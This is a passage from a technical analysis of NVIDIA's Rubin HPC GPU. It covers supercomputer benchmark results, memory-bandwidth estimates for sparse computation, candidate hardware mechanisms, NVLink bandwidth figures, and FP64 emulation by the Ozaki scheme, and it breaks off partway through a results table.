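Supercomputer rankings show the same gap. The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge dense system of equations in FP64. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a sparse system and spends most of its time on sparse matrix operations. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine scored 2.198 exaflops on HPL and 22 petaflops on HPCG in the November results. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the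 machine's theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, so it reaches 80 percent of its peak on dense work and 0.8 percent on sparse work.

TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists both results for ten machines as of June. The table includes six of them, with percentages calculated from its figures.

| Machine | Main processor | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | LX2 (CPU) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
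| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | Fujitsu A64FX (CPU) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |
| Alps | NVIDIA GH200 | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, is ninth on HPL but third on HPCG because its processors have high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. The two NVIDIA machines at the bottom are a better test of the roofline. Alps is more than three times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but slightly slower on HPCG. Each B200 in CHIE-4 has twice the memory bandwidth of a GH200 in Alps (8 terabytes per second against 4) and little more than half the peak FP64 speed (37 teraflops against 67). The roofline therefore predicts that CHIE-4's ratio of HPCG to HPL should be about 3.6 times that of Alps, and the measured figure is 3.3 times.

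On HPCG, CHIE-4's B200 GPUs already reach 69 percent of the simple bound for sparse multiplication. TOP500 counts each SM as a core, so a server with eight B200s and two 56-core CPUs has 1,296 cores (8 × 148 + 2 × 56). CHIE-4's 662,256 cores equal exactly 511 such servers, or 4,088 GPUs. Its HPCG result is therefore 0.92 teraflops per GPU, and the bound for a B200 is 1.33 teraflops (8 × 2/12).

That leaves less room for sparse data acceleration than the 1 percent figures suggest. A feature that only reduced wasted bandwidth could speed up HPCG on such a machine by at most about 45 percent. This estimate is rough because HPCG also includes other operations and a vendor may store the matrix more compactly. HPCG's matrix comes from a regular grid, which makes it a fairly easy case, so an irregular mesh would leave more room for improvement.

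### How much bandwidth a "balanced design" would need

Dividing memory bandwidth by the number of CUDA cores is the simplest way to test NVIDIA's promise that data movement will grow along with compute. Standard Rubin has 767 megabytes per second of bandwidth per core. At the clock speed of 2.27 gigahertz calculated earlier, each core gets one new FP32 number from memory every 12 cycles, and in that time it can do 24 operations.

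Keeping that ratio with 50,000 cores would take about 38 terabytes per second (767 megabytes × 50,000). NVIDIA hasn't given a bandwidth figure. Standard Rubin has eight memory stacks that provide 2.75 terabytes per second each. Rubin HPC would need 14 of the same stacks, or eight that are each 75 percent faster. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, so the faster stacks would have to raise the speed of each line from 10.7 to 18.8 gigabits per second. That would be a very large jump in two years. More stacks seem likelier, and would fit a large package better than a small one.

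But NVIDIA compares Rubin HPC with Blackwell, which makes the test much easier to pass. A B200 has about 420 megabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each core. Rubin HPC would need 21 terabytes per second to match that ratio, slightly less than standard Rubin has. NVIDIA could therefore give Rubin HPC the same memory as standard Rubin and still fairly call it balanced relative to Blackwell. In that case, a sparse multiplication that already uses memory well would run no faster on Rubin HPC than on standard Rubin, despite at least 74 percent more cores.

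NVIDIA may also mean data movement inside the chip, between the caches and the cores. More bandwidth there would help programs that reuse their data. Lilly credits NVLink 7 with keeping the cores supplied with data, but NVLink carries data between chips, so it can't help a GPU that is waiting for data from its own memory.

### Different meanings of "sparse"

Sparse data acceleration is easy to confuse with structured sparsity, an existing feature of NVIDIA's AI chips. Structured sparsity lets a tensor core skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, in which at most two of every four neighbouring values are nonzero. The hardware stores 0, 5, 0, 3 as 5 and 3 plus their positions, then does half the multiplications. According to Tom's Hardware, standard Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaflops in the four-bit format is a sparse figure, so it counts operations the chip skips.

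In standard Rubin, structured sparsity mainly speeds up attention, the step in which a language model weighs each part of its input against the others. According to NVIDIA's architecture article, the GPU calculates the attention scores in full, compresses them into the two-in-four pattern and does the remaining steps on the compressed version. NVIDIA claimed that this doubles the speed of those later steps, according to ServeTheHome's coverage of its talk at the Hot Chips 2026 conference. NVIDIA illustrated the accuracy with two nearly identical images, but ServeTheHome points out that this is a single handpicked example.

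None of this helps much with a simulation's matrices. In the heat example, each row has seven nonzeros among a million entries. The two-in-four format would still store half the entries, taking 4 terabytes, compared with 84 megabytes for a format that stores only the nonzeros. An AI model can also work without some small scores, but deleting an entry from the heat matrix would cut the connection between two cells. NVIDIA's tensor cores have so far supported structured sparsity only at precisions lower than FP64.

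Commentators also disagree about what "sparse data" means in the Rubin HPC announcement. Deutscher defines it as data with many zeros and gives the example of a telescope that records zeros where no stars are visible. Peddie describes the feature as "hardware that speeds access to scattered data".

Deutscher's definition is the usual one, and the two definitions are related. If only 1 percent of the pixels in a million-pixel image are bright and the rest are zero, storing every pixel in FP32 takes 4 megabytes, while storing the 10,000 bright ones with their positions takes 80 kilobytes. But a program using the compact version has to jump around in memory to find what it needs, so removing the zeros creates scattered access.

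Peddie's reading fits NVIDIA's list of operations better. A temperature grid has a value at every point, and a list of numbers to sort may contain no zeros, so hardware that only skipped zeros wouldn't speed up stencils or sorting. NVIDIA's description also refers to scattered values and doesn't mention zeros. But NVIDIA lists reductions too, and a reduction such as a plain sum over an ordinary list involves neither zeros nor scattered access, so "sparse data acceleration" may well be a name for several improvements to the memory system.

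### Candidate mechanisms

NVIDIA hasn't said which hardware it will use. Existing chips and architecture research suggest four main possibilities: a gather unit, earlier calculation of addresses, smaller memory accesses and larger caches.

A gather unit takes a list of positions and returns the values in one compact block, so the cores don't have to request each value. Google has used hardware of this kind, called SparseCore, in several generations of its AI chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi et al., 2023) reports that SparseCore speeds up models that rely on large look-up tables by 5 to 7 times, while using about 5 percent of the chip's area and power. Those tables have long rows, so most of the data in each fetch is useful. A simulation that needs single 8-byte numbers would gain less.

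*DX100* (Khadem and colleagues, 2025) describes a gather unit for CPUs that also reorders requests to group those for nearby parts of memory, and merges duplicates. In simulations of 12 programs from scientific computing, databases and graph analysis, the unit made a multicore processor 2.6 times as fast on average. The gain on a GPU would probably be smaller, because GPUs already merge requests from a group of 32 threads when the addresses are close together.

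NVIDIA already has a starting point in its Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a unit that copies blocks of data into an SM while the cores do other work. On Blackwell, the TMA can also collect four separate rows of a matrix with one instruction. Standard Rubin also lets a program change the starting address and spacing within the instruction instead of rewriting an in-memory description of the data. This reduces the overhead of fetching blocks from many different places. NVIDIA designed this feature for AI models that switch between many sets of weights, and the TMA handles blocks rather than single values, but extending it to long lists of single values would be a natural next step.

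Calculating addresses earlier helps with a different problem. A program has to fetch a column number before it can request the corresponding temperature, so it waits twice. Hardware that reads the column numbers in advance can start the second fetch before a core needs the result. *Indirection Stream Semantic Register Architecture for Efficient Sparse-Dense Linear Algebra* (Scheffler et al., 2021) describes adding such hardware to a small processor core, which sped up sparse operations by as much as 7.2 times. That core had been spending most of its instructions on addresses and loop control, whereas a GPU with plenty of threads hides much of the delay from waiting for data. The benefit would be greatest for programs with few threads. In the earlier example with 512 threads per SM, going from one fetch per thread to three would be enough to use the full bandwidth.

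If memory could deliver 8 bytes at a time, less bandwidth would be wasted, and the limit in the table above would rise from 1.0 to 2.2 teraflops. But HBM delivers data in bursts of about 32 bytes, so NVIDIA would need a different kind of memory, and memory makers design mainly for AI customers, who read long blocks. *Fine-Grained DRAM* (2017), by O'Connor and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed dividing memory chips into many small units that work independently. In the paper's simulations, a GPU with this memory ran 19 percent faster than one with HBM of the same total bandwidth. The gain came from having more accesses under way at once, and the size of each access stayed the same.

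Larger caches are the most conventional option, and they help existing programs without rewriting. The vector of a million temperatures takes 8 megabytes, which already fits in a B200's cache of roughly 126 megabytes. A vector for 100 million cells takes 800 megabytes and doesn't fit. For the stencil on a grid of 1,000 points in each direction, the cache has to hold about three layers, or 24 megabytes. A weather model with 20 variables at each point would need 480 megabytes. In *At the Locus of Performance*, Domke and colleagues (2023) simulated a future CPU with very large caches stacked on top of it and found an average gain of 9.56 times per chip for programs sensitive to cache size. The simulated chip also had many more cores than the baseline, so the cache accounts for only part of the gain.

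The table gives a judgement of where each mechanism would help.

| Mechanism | Sparse matrices | Stencils | Sorting | Reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather unit | Yes | Little | Only if it can also write to scattered places | Grouped ones only |
| Earlier address calculation | Yes, especially with few threads | A little | A little | Little |
| Smaller memory accesses | Yes, for irregular meshes | Little | Yes, for scattered writes | Grouped ones only |
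| Larger caches | Yes, if the vector fits | Yes | Yes, by collecting writes | Grouped ones only |

No mechanism covers all four columns well, which is another reason to expect a combination. An extended TMA and larger caches are the most likely choice, since NVIDIA already builds both and neither requires special memory. Smaller memory accesses seem the least likely. None of the four mechanisms would speed up a plain sum much, because it mostly needs more bandwidth.

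### The role of the CUDA-X libraries

The mechanism also determines how much software has to change. A larger cache works automatically, but a program usually needs special instructions to use a gather unit. NVIDIA can add these instructions to CUDA-X, its collection of ready-made GPU routines. ServerNews reports that Rubin HPC will use CUDA-X libraries and that NVIDIA expects AI agents to call them too.

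A laboratory whose program calls CUDA-X for its sparse matrices could benefit by installing a new version of CUDA-X, which also has well-tuned routines for sorting and reductions. Stencils are harder, because most weather and fluid codes contain hand-written loops, often in Fortran. Unless NVIDIA's compilers can recognise those loops, somebody will have to rewrite them.

NVIDIA is still expanding the sparse part of the collection. A week after announcing Rubin HPC, it published an article on version 1.0 of cuDSS, a library that solves sparse systems of equations directly. NVIDIA's *HPC / Scientific Computing* page calls such systems the core of nearly every engineering and scientific simulation. Direct solvers gather nonzeros into small dense blocks and do a lot of arithmetic on each block, so they depend more on FP64 speed and less on scattered memory access than the repeated multiplications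 in HPCG do. Two sparse engineering programs can therefore gain very different amounts from the new chip.

Other additions serve narrower fields. Deutscher mentions cuSpa, which speeds up the polygon calculations biologists use to study cell shapes and interactions. Libraries like this can matter more than a new chip. NVIDIA claims that its black-hole library cuts a month of analysis to eight minutes, a speed-up of about 5,400 times without Rubin HPC, though the comparison presumably starts from much slower software, perhaps running on CPUs. A vendor could easily credit a new chip with a gain that came from a new library.

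### Benchmarks to ask for

A few measurements would show most of what a buyer needs to know about sparse data acceleration, and NVIDIA could publish them as soon as it has working chips:

- Memory bandwidth from STREAM, a standard test that reads and writes long lists in order. This sets the roofline for everything else.
- The rate at which the GPU can read single 8-byte values at random from a list much larger than its cache. With 32-byte fetches, the useful data can't exceed a quarter of the peak bandwidth, so a higher result would mean that NVIDIA had found a way to make smaller accesses.
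- FP64 sparse multiplication on named matrices from the SuiteSparse collection, a public set taken from real problems. The set should include irregular meshes, and the time should include any conversion of the matrix into a special format.
- HPCG per GPU. If Rubin HPC comes as close to its roofline as CHIE-4 does, it should score about 2.5 teraflops with 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 4.4 with 38.

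The most important test is the buyer's own application, run at the problem size the laboratory uses. A smaller problem may fit in the cache and make the memory system look better than it is. NVIDIA claims three times Blackwell's performance, in a statement Lilly quotes, but doesn't name a program, so a buyer should ask for results for each application. The old and new chips should run the same version of each library, so that software gains aren't counted as hardware gains. If NVIDIA allows it, the most informative comparison would be between runs on Rubin HPC with sparse data acceleration on and off.

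A laboratory can begin its part of the estimate now by measuring what share of its code's running time goes to the four operations. If they take 60 percent and the new chip doubles their speed with everything else unchanged, the whole program becomes 1.43 times as fast (1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 2)). Even if they took no time, the program would be only 2.5 times as fast.

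## What NVLink 7 adds when a simulation spans several GPUs

The estimates so far are for a single GPU, but many simulations need several, either to get the answer sooner or because the data don't fit in one GPU's memory. A weather model with 20 FP64 variables at each of a billion grid points takes 160 gigabytes, and a program that keeps the old values while it calculates the new ones needs 320, more than standard Rubin's 288. On Rubin HPC, NVLink 7 will carry data between the GPUs, but NVIDIA has disclosed nothing about the link except its generation number.

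### What the GPUs exchange

A program usually divides the simulated space into regions and gives one to each GPU. In a heat simulation, the new temperature at a point depends on the temperatures at neighbouring points, and at the edge of a region some of those are in another GPU's memory. Before each step, every GPU therefore sends its outermost layer of values to the GPUs that hold the adjacent regions. The data sent grows with a region's surface area, while the calculation grows with its volume, so large regions need little communication relative to calculation.

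The GPUs also have to combine results from the whole simulation. For example, a solver for sparse systems adds up the remaining error over all points to decide whether to continue. Each GPU adds up the error in its own region and contributes one 8-byte number to a global sum, and none can go on until the total arrives.

The time for either exchange follows roughly from this formula:

transfer time = latency + bytes / bandwidth

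Latency is the delay before the first data arrive, and bandwidth is the rate after that. NVIDIA hasn't given a latency for NVLink 7, but suppose it is 5 microseconds between two GPUs, including the software (an invented but reasonable figure). At 1.5 terabytes per second, sending the 8 bytes of a global sum adds only about 5 trillionths of a second, so doubling the bandwidth makes no noticeable difference. Bandwidth matters more than latency only for messages larger than 7.5 megabytes.

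Bandwidth also depends on where the GPUs are. NVLink connects GPUs inside a node or a rack, up to 72 in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. The number in these names is the number of GPUs that NVLink connects. GPUs in different racks communicate through network cards, which give each standard Rubin GPU less than a sixth of NVLink's bandwidth.

NVLink-C2C, a link related to NVLink, connects the Vera CPU to its GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Deutscher incorrectly describes NVLink itself as the link between GPUs and CPUs. GPUs can exchange boundary values directly, without sending them through a CPU.

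### Why the published bandwidths disagree

NVIDIA listed NVLink 6 at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU when it launched the Rubin platform, then lowered the figure to 3.0 in late October 2026. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) also reports that memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, while bandwidth between racks rose from 0.4 to 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU. The new NVLink totals match the lower figure. An NVL72 rack has 216 terabytes per second (72 × 3), and a board with two GPUs has 6, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026).

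Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, calls this a quiet edit to the specification sheet. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), NVIDIA has since told Wccftech that the old figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. So 19.2 terabytes per second is the memory bandwidth to use for standard Rubin, and memory-bound estimates that assume 22 are about 15 percent too high.

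The revision also explains most of the disagreement in the coverage of Rubin HPC. Lilly gives the current figure for NVLink 6, 3 terabytes per second. Deutscher gives the old figure with the wrong unit, "3.6 terabits" instead of terabytes, which is too low by a factor of eight. The mistake is easy to miss because 3.6 terabits equals 0.45 terabytes, the revised bandwidth of the network. StorageReview makes the opposite mistake, listing a network card at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of terabits.

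ServerNews is the only outlet to give a bandwidth for NVLink 7 in its coverage of the new chip. It acknowledges that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed one, but says that earlier reports, which it doesn't name, put it at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU. If that figure is right, NVLink 7 will be 20 percent faster than NVLink 6 but will only match the speed NVIDIA originally promised for NVLink 6.

NVIDIA's NVLink figures add both directions together. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* labels them as bidirectional, and the hardware specifications confirm this. According to SemiAnalysis, each standard Rubin GPU has 36 NVLink connections of 400 gigabits per second, which total 1.8 terabytes per second, half the quoted 3.6. The network figure also adds both directions. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a copy of an NVIDIA technical article, gives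 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, which is 0.2 terabytes per second, half the quoted 0.4.

| Link | Both directions, per GPU | Each direction, per GPU | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 1.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 6 (standard Rubin), original target | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 6 (standard Rubin), final | 3.0 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| NVLink 7 (Rubin HPC) | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s, if it counts both | ServerNews, from unnamed reports |
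| Network between racks (NVL72), final | 0.45 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s | NVIDIA |

HBM's data lines carry either reads or writes at any moment, so reads and writes share the 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A GPU that is only reading from memory can use all of it, whereas one that is only sending data over NVLink can use half of the advertised NVLink bandwidth.

### NVLink 7 on NVIDIA's roadmaps

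NVIDIA first announced NVLink 7 for a different product, at its GTC conference in March 2025. This was a rack of Rubin Ultra chips called NVL576, with 1.5 petabytes per second of NVLink 7 bandwidth in total. NVIDIA was then counting each die as a GPU, so the 576 in the name refers to dies, which were in 144 packages. That is 2.6 terabytes per second per die or 10.4 per package, and neither matches the figure of 3.6 terabytes per second.

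Even these results are uncertain. In notes on the systems in that keynote, Sun points out that NVIDIA's memory bandwidth figures for a single Rubin GPU didn't match those for the whole system. The NVLink total could have a similar problem.

By 2026 the rack was called Kyber NVL144, where 144 is the number of GPU packages. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, describes it as joining 144 GPUs through NVLink 7 over copper. SemiAnalysis expects the rack to slip to 2028 because of problems with a large internal circuit board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). NVIDIA's only reply was "Our roadmap is intact". If the report is right, Kyber will arrive in the same year as Rubin HPC, and laboratories may have little experience with NVLink 7 when they order.

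NVIDIA's figure of 1.5 petabytes per second is for a Rubin Ultra rack. It doesn't necessarily apply to Rubin HPC, because NVIDIA can give the two chips different numbers of links.

NVIDIA's promise of a "balanced design" is another way to check ServerNews's figure of 3.6 terabytes per second. NVLink 6 gives standard Rubin about 105 megabytes per second for each CUDA core (3.0 terabytes per second / 28,672 cores). With 50,000 cores, Rubin HPC would have only 72 megabytes per second for each core, 31 percent less. It would need 5.2 terabytes per second to match standard Rubin's bandwidth per core, and about 4.75 to match the Blackwell B200's. Either ServerNews's figure is too low or NVIDIA's idea of balance doesn't include NVLink. The figure being too low is quite possible, since two Rubin Ultra dies at the 2025 rate would also have had 5.2 terabytes per second.

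### A cubic grid on four GPUs

How much NVLink 7 helps a simulation depends on how much data its GPUs exchange. For example, a simulation might use a cube with 2,000 grid points in each direction (8 billion in total), with one FP64 value per point and a seven-point stencil (each point and its six nearest neighbours).

Cutting the cube in half in two directions gives four columns of 1,000 × 1,000 × 2,000 points, one per GPU. Each column shares a face of 2 million points with each of two neighbours. It shares only an edge with the diagonal column, and this stencil doesn't need data from there. In every step, each GPU therefore sends 2 × 2 million × 8 bytes, or 32 megabytes, and receives the same amount. Four flat slabs would be easier to program, but the GPUs holding the two middle slabs would each send 64 megabytes.

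At 3.6 terabytes per second, a GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second while receiving at the same rate. The transfer takes:

32 megabytes / 1.8 terabytes per second = 18 microseconds

Meanwhile, each GPU has to update 2 billion points. With perfect caching, it reads 8 bytes and writes 8 bytes for each, or 32 gigabytes in total. At standard Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second this takes 1,667 microseconds, half of it for reading. The transfer takes about 1 percent as long as the memory traffic. Rubin HPC's memory could be faster, but even at 33.5 terabytes per second, the bandwidth that would match its increase in cores, the transfer would take only about 2 percent as long. (The earlier estimate of 38 assumed standard Rubin's old figure of 22.)

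The table repeats the calculation for smaller cubes. It leaves out latency.

| Points in each direction | Memory traffic per GPU | Time for memory traffic | Data sent per GPU | Transfer at 3.0 TB/s | Transfer at 3.6 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 GB | 1,667 µs | 32 MB | 21 µs | 18 µs |
| 1,000 | 4 GB | 208 µs | 8 MB | 5.3 µs | 4.4 µs |
| 500 | 0.5 GB | 26 µs | 2 MB | 1.3 µs | 1.1 µs |

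Halving the cube's sides cuts the memory traffic by a factor of eight but the boundary data only by a factor of four, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. Even so, going from 3.0 to 3.6 terabytes per second would save less than 1 percent of the total time in every row. A well-written program would gain nothing from the faster link, because it updates the edges of each region first and sends them while it works on the interior.

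Adding variables hardly changes the result. A model with 20 values per point moves 20 times as much data over NVLink, but also 20 times as much to and from memory. A stencil that reaches three points in each direction puts more load on NVLink because each GPU has to send three layers instead of one.

### When a faster link helps

Programs benefit much more when every GPU needs data from the whole grid. A common example is the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which breaks a field down into waves and which turbulence simulations and many materials codes rely on. An FFT on a three-dimensional grid processes one direction at a time, and in at least one direction each line of points runs across all four GPUs. The GPUs must therefore rearrange the grid, each sending three-quarters of its data to the others.

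For the 2,000-point cube, each GPU has 16 gigabytes of data and sends 12 gigabytes. The transfer takes 8.0 milliseconds at 3.0 terabytes per second and 6.7 at 3.6. Reading and writing the data once for each direction of the cube takes another 5.0 milliseconds. If the program doesn't overlap the transfer with this memory access, the faster link cuts the total from 13.0 to 11.7 milliseconds, making the transform 11 percent faster. A link with twice the bandwidth of NVLink 6 would make it 44 percent faster.

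Higher bandwidth does not speed up global sums. Four GPUs can combine their numbers in two rounds, which takes 10 microseconds at the assumed latency of 5 microseconds per round. A solver that needs two sums per step would spend 20 microseconds on them. For the 500-point cube, that is nearly as long as the 26 microseconds of memory traffic and about 15 times as long as the boundary transfer at 3.0 terabytes per second. For small problems spread over many GPUs, NVLink 7's latency therefore matters more than its bandwidth.

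### The four-GPU node

The benefit also depends on how many GPUs NVLink 7 will connect. The only clue for Rubin HPC is the four-GPU node that ServerNews describes, which has more than 200,000 CUDA cores. The node has two "superchips", each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs.

The existing Vera Rubin NVL4 has the same layout with standard Rubin GPUs, totalling 114,688 CUDA cores. NVIDIA designed that system for scientific computing and connects its CPUs and GPUs through NVLink-C2C. In June 2026, NVIDIA said it expected manufacturers to offer NVL4 systems in the fourth quarter. Reusing the design for Rubin HPC would make sense, since supercomputing centres will already have racks, cooling and software for it.

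But this arrangement is unconfirmed. ServerNews attributes the description to NVIDIA without quoting it, and NVIDIA hasn't published a specification for a Rubin HPC node. The number of processors doesn't determine how many GPUs NVLink connects. A tray in the NVL72 rack also has four GPUs and two CPUs, but NVLink connects it to the other 17 trays. ServerNews uses the name NVL4, which suggests that NVLink would connect only four GPUs on Rubin HPC.

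A faster NVLink would be of limited value on a large machine, because GPUs in different nodes exchange data over a slower network. Suppose a simulation runs on thousands of GPUs, each holding a cube of points with 1,000 on a side. A GPU in the middle sends one face of its cube to each of six neighbours. If each node has four GPUs arranged as a square, two of those neighbours are in the same node and the other four are across the network. With standard Rubin's figures, sending two faces over NVLink takes 11 microseconds and sending four over the network takes 142. The two transfers can happen at the same time, so the GPU waits for the network however fast NVLink is.

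The network may be even slower in an NVL4 system. HardverFokusz.hu lists the system's network bandwidth as 1 terabyte per second. If all four GPUs share that, each has 0.25 terabytes per second instead of the 0.45 in an NVL72 rack, and the network transfer takes 256 microseconds.

A larger NVLink group would keep more traffic off the network. In a four-GPU node, two-thirds of the faces border GPUs in other nodes. In a group of 72 GPUs arranged as a 3 × 4 × 6 block, only a quarter of the faces border GPUs outside the group.

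Transfer time also depends on how the GPUs in a node are wired. In Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, each GPU in a four-GPU node connects directly to the other three, so a third of its NVLink bandwidth goes to each. With this wiring, a third of the links would go unused in the earlier example, because each column exchanges data with only two neighbours. At 3.6 terabytes per second, the transfer would take 27 microseconds instead of 18. An FFT would not be slowed, because it sends equal amounts of data to all three GPUs.

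## How to judge the missing double-precision figure

NVIDIA hasn't said how fast Rubin HPC will be in FP64. This is the biggest gap in the announcement for some laboratories, but it hardly matters to those whose programs are limited by memory speed or can use FP32 instead. NVIDIA can also deliver FP64 results either with dedicated circuits or by emulation, which combines many low-precision multiplications on tensor cores. A single "FP64" figure could mislead because emulation suits only some programs.

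### Why many simulations need FP64

No thermometer measures to seven digits, so FP32 might seem precise enough for physics, but its rounding errors add up over millions of steps.

Suppose a program tracks simulated time by adding 0.1 seconds at every step. After ten million steps its clock should show 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In FP32 it shows 1,087,937, which is about a day too much. Above 524,288, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so each step adds 0.125 instead of 0.1. In FP64 the same loop ends within 0.0002 seconds of the right answer.

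Programmers can avoid this mistake by counting the steps and multiplying by 0.1. It is harder to avoid in quantities that build up step by step, such as the heat in an ocean or the energy of a gas.

AMD's white paper *Precision at Scale* uses climate models to argue that small errors cascade in FP32. This is a fair concern for models that have to conserve heat over centuries, but not for all weather and climate work. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its main forecasts mostly in FP32 since 2021. A ten-day forecast starts from measurements whose errors are far larger than FP32's rounding errors.

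Many other codes need FP64 only in places, or not at all. Molecular dynamics programs often calculate each force in FP32 and add them up in a more precise format. Seismic imaging, which maps rock layers from echoes, normally uses FP32 throughout. Some solvers find an approximate answer in low precision, calculate the remaining error in FP64, correct the answer and repeat. This works as long as the equations aren't too sensitive to small changes in their inputs. A laboratory can get a first idea of its needs by running its code in both FP32 and FP64 and comparing the results.

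### Native FP64 from Hopper to standard Rubin

A GPU can do native FP64 arithmetic in two kinds of circuit, vector units and tensor cores. Any program can use the vector units, which do separate multiply-adds, but FP64 tensor cores help only programs that do a lot of matrix multiplication.

The table lists NVIDIA's figures in teraflops. The Hopper speeds appear in Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers*. The B300 figure comes from an NVIDIA datasheet that Matsuoka (2026) cites in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, and the standard Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's current product page. The last column shows vector speed divided by memory bandwidth.

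| GPU | Vector FP64 | Matrix FP64 | Memory bandwidth | Vector operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (GH200) | 34 | 67 | 4 TB/s | 8.5 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 37 to 40 | 37 to 40 | 8 TB/s | 4.6 to 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 8 TB/s | 0.16 |
| Standard Rubin | 33 | No separate native figure | 19.2 TB/s | 1.7 |

Apart from the B300, FP64 vector speed has barely changed since Hopper came out in 2022, while memory bandwidth has grown almost fivefold. FP64 matrix speed fell by 40 percent or more from Hopper to Blackwell. In the B300, NVIDIA cut FP64 speed by about 97 percent from the B200 to make room for AI circuits. Matsuoka gives the example of a stencil calculation that does half an operation per byte. The B300's memory could supply enough data for 4 teraflops, but its FP64 circuits can only reach 1.3.

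Standard Rubin recovered most of that speed. Its 33 teraflops work out to 32 FP64 multiply-adds per SM per clock cycle (33 trillion / (224 × 2 × 2.27 billion)), half the B200's 64. It comes close to the B200's total only because it has more SMs and a faster clock.

Digital Citizen's table also lists "matrix" speeds of 150 teraflops for Blackwell and 200 for Rubin. Both figures are emulated, so they don't show a large improvement on Hopper's 67. NVIDIA says in a footnote to its June datasheet that the 200 is a peak for emulation on tensor cores.

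### How the Ozaki scheme works

The usual method of emulation is the Ozaki scheme, which takes its name from the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It multiplies two dense FP64 matrices, an operation programmers call DGEMM, in three steps:

1. **Split.** The software scales the numbers in each matrix and cuts every one into pieces of a few bits. The leading pieces form one matrix, the next pieces form another, and so on. Each of these matrices, or slices, has the same shape as the original.
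2. **Multiply.** The tensor cores multiply slices of the first matrix by slices of the second. If the pieces are small whole numbers, the tensor cores can add up thousands of products without rounding.
3. **Recombine.** The software shifts each partial result to its proper place value and adds the results together in FP64.

The same trick works with decimal numbers. A machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers can still multiply 4,723 by 5,816 if the numbers are split into 47 and 23, and 58 and 16. The four products are 47 × 58 = 2,726, 47 × 16 = 752, 23 × 58 = 1,334 and 23 × 16 = 368. Recombining them gives the exact answer, 2,726 × 10,000 + (752 + 1,334) × 100 + 368 = 27,468,968.

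The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of slices. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching FP64 takes seven or eight slices of eight-bit whole numbers (INT8). Splitting each matrix into eight slices requires up to 64 multiplications, although the software can skip the ones that contribute least.

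A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer multiplications because it uses remainders instead of digits. For example, to calculate 23 × 31, dividing 23 by 9, 10 and 11 leaves remainders of 5, 3 and 1, and dividing 31 leaves 4, 1 and 9. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing each product by the same divisor leaves 2, 3 and 9. Only one number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) leaves those three remainders, and it is 713, the right answer. With INT8, Ozaki II needs 15 or 16 divisors to match FP64, and one matrix multiplication for each.

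NVIDIA's latest AI chips are much faster in FP8, an eight-bit floating-point format, than in INT8. FP8 represents whole numbers less efficiently, so each divisor takes three multiplications. With 12 divisors and one more multiplication for the whole calculation, the total is 37. Standard Rubin does 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second, so Matsuoka's theoretical ceiling is 17,500 / 37 = 473 double-precision teraflops. NVIDIA's figure of 200 teraflops is 42 percent of that.

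Four-bit arithmetic could also emulate double precision. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows how to reproduce INT8 multiplication exactly on four-bit tensor cores. The method was competitive with an existing FP8 program and beat it on matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. This matters because NVIDIA has been increasing four-bit speed fastest.

### What tests of emulation found

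The most detailed tests come from Świrydowicz and colleagues, who all work at AMD. They ran GEMMul8, an open-source version of Ozaki II from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, on one AMD GPU and two NVIDIA GPUs. The table gives the GPUs' speeds for square matrices in teraflops, first with native FP64 and then with emulation. The emulation used INT8 with 16 divisors on the MI355X and B200, and FP8 with 12 divisors on the GB300, a version of the B300.

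| Rows and columns | AMD MI355X | NVIDIA B200 | NVIDIA GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38.3 / 6.7 | 27.1 / 7.7 | 1.1 / 4.6 |
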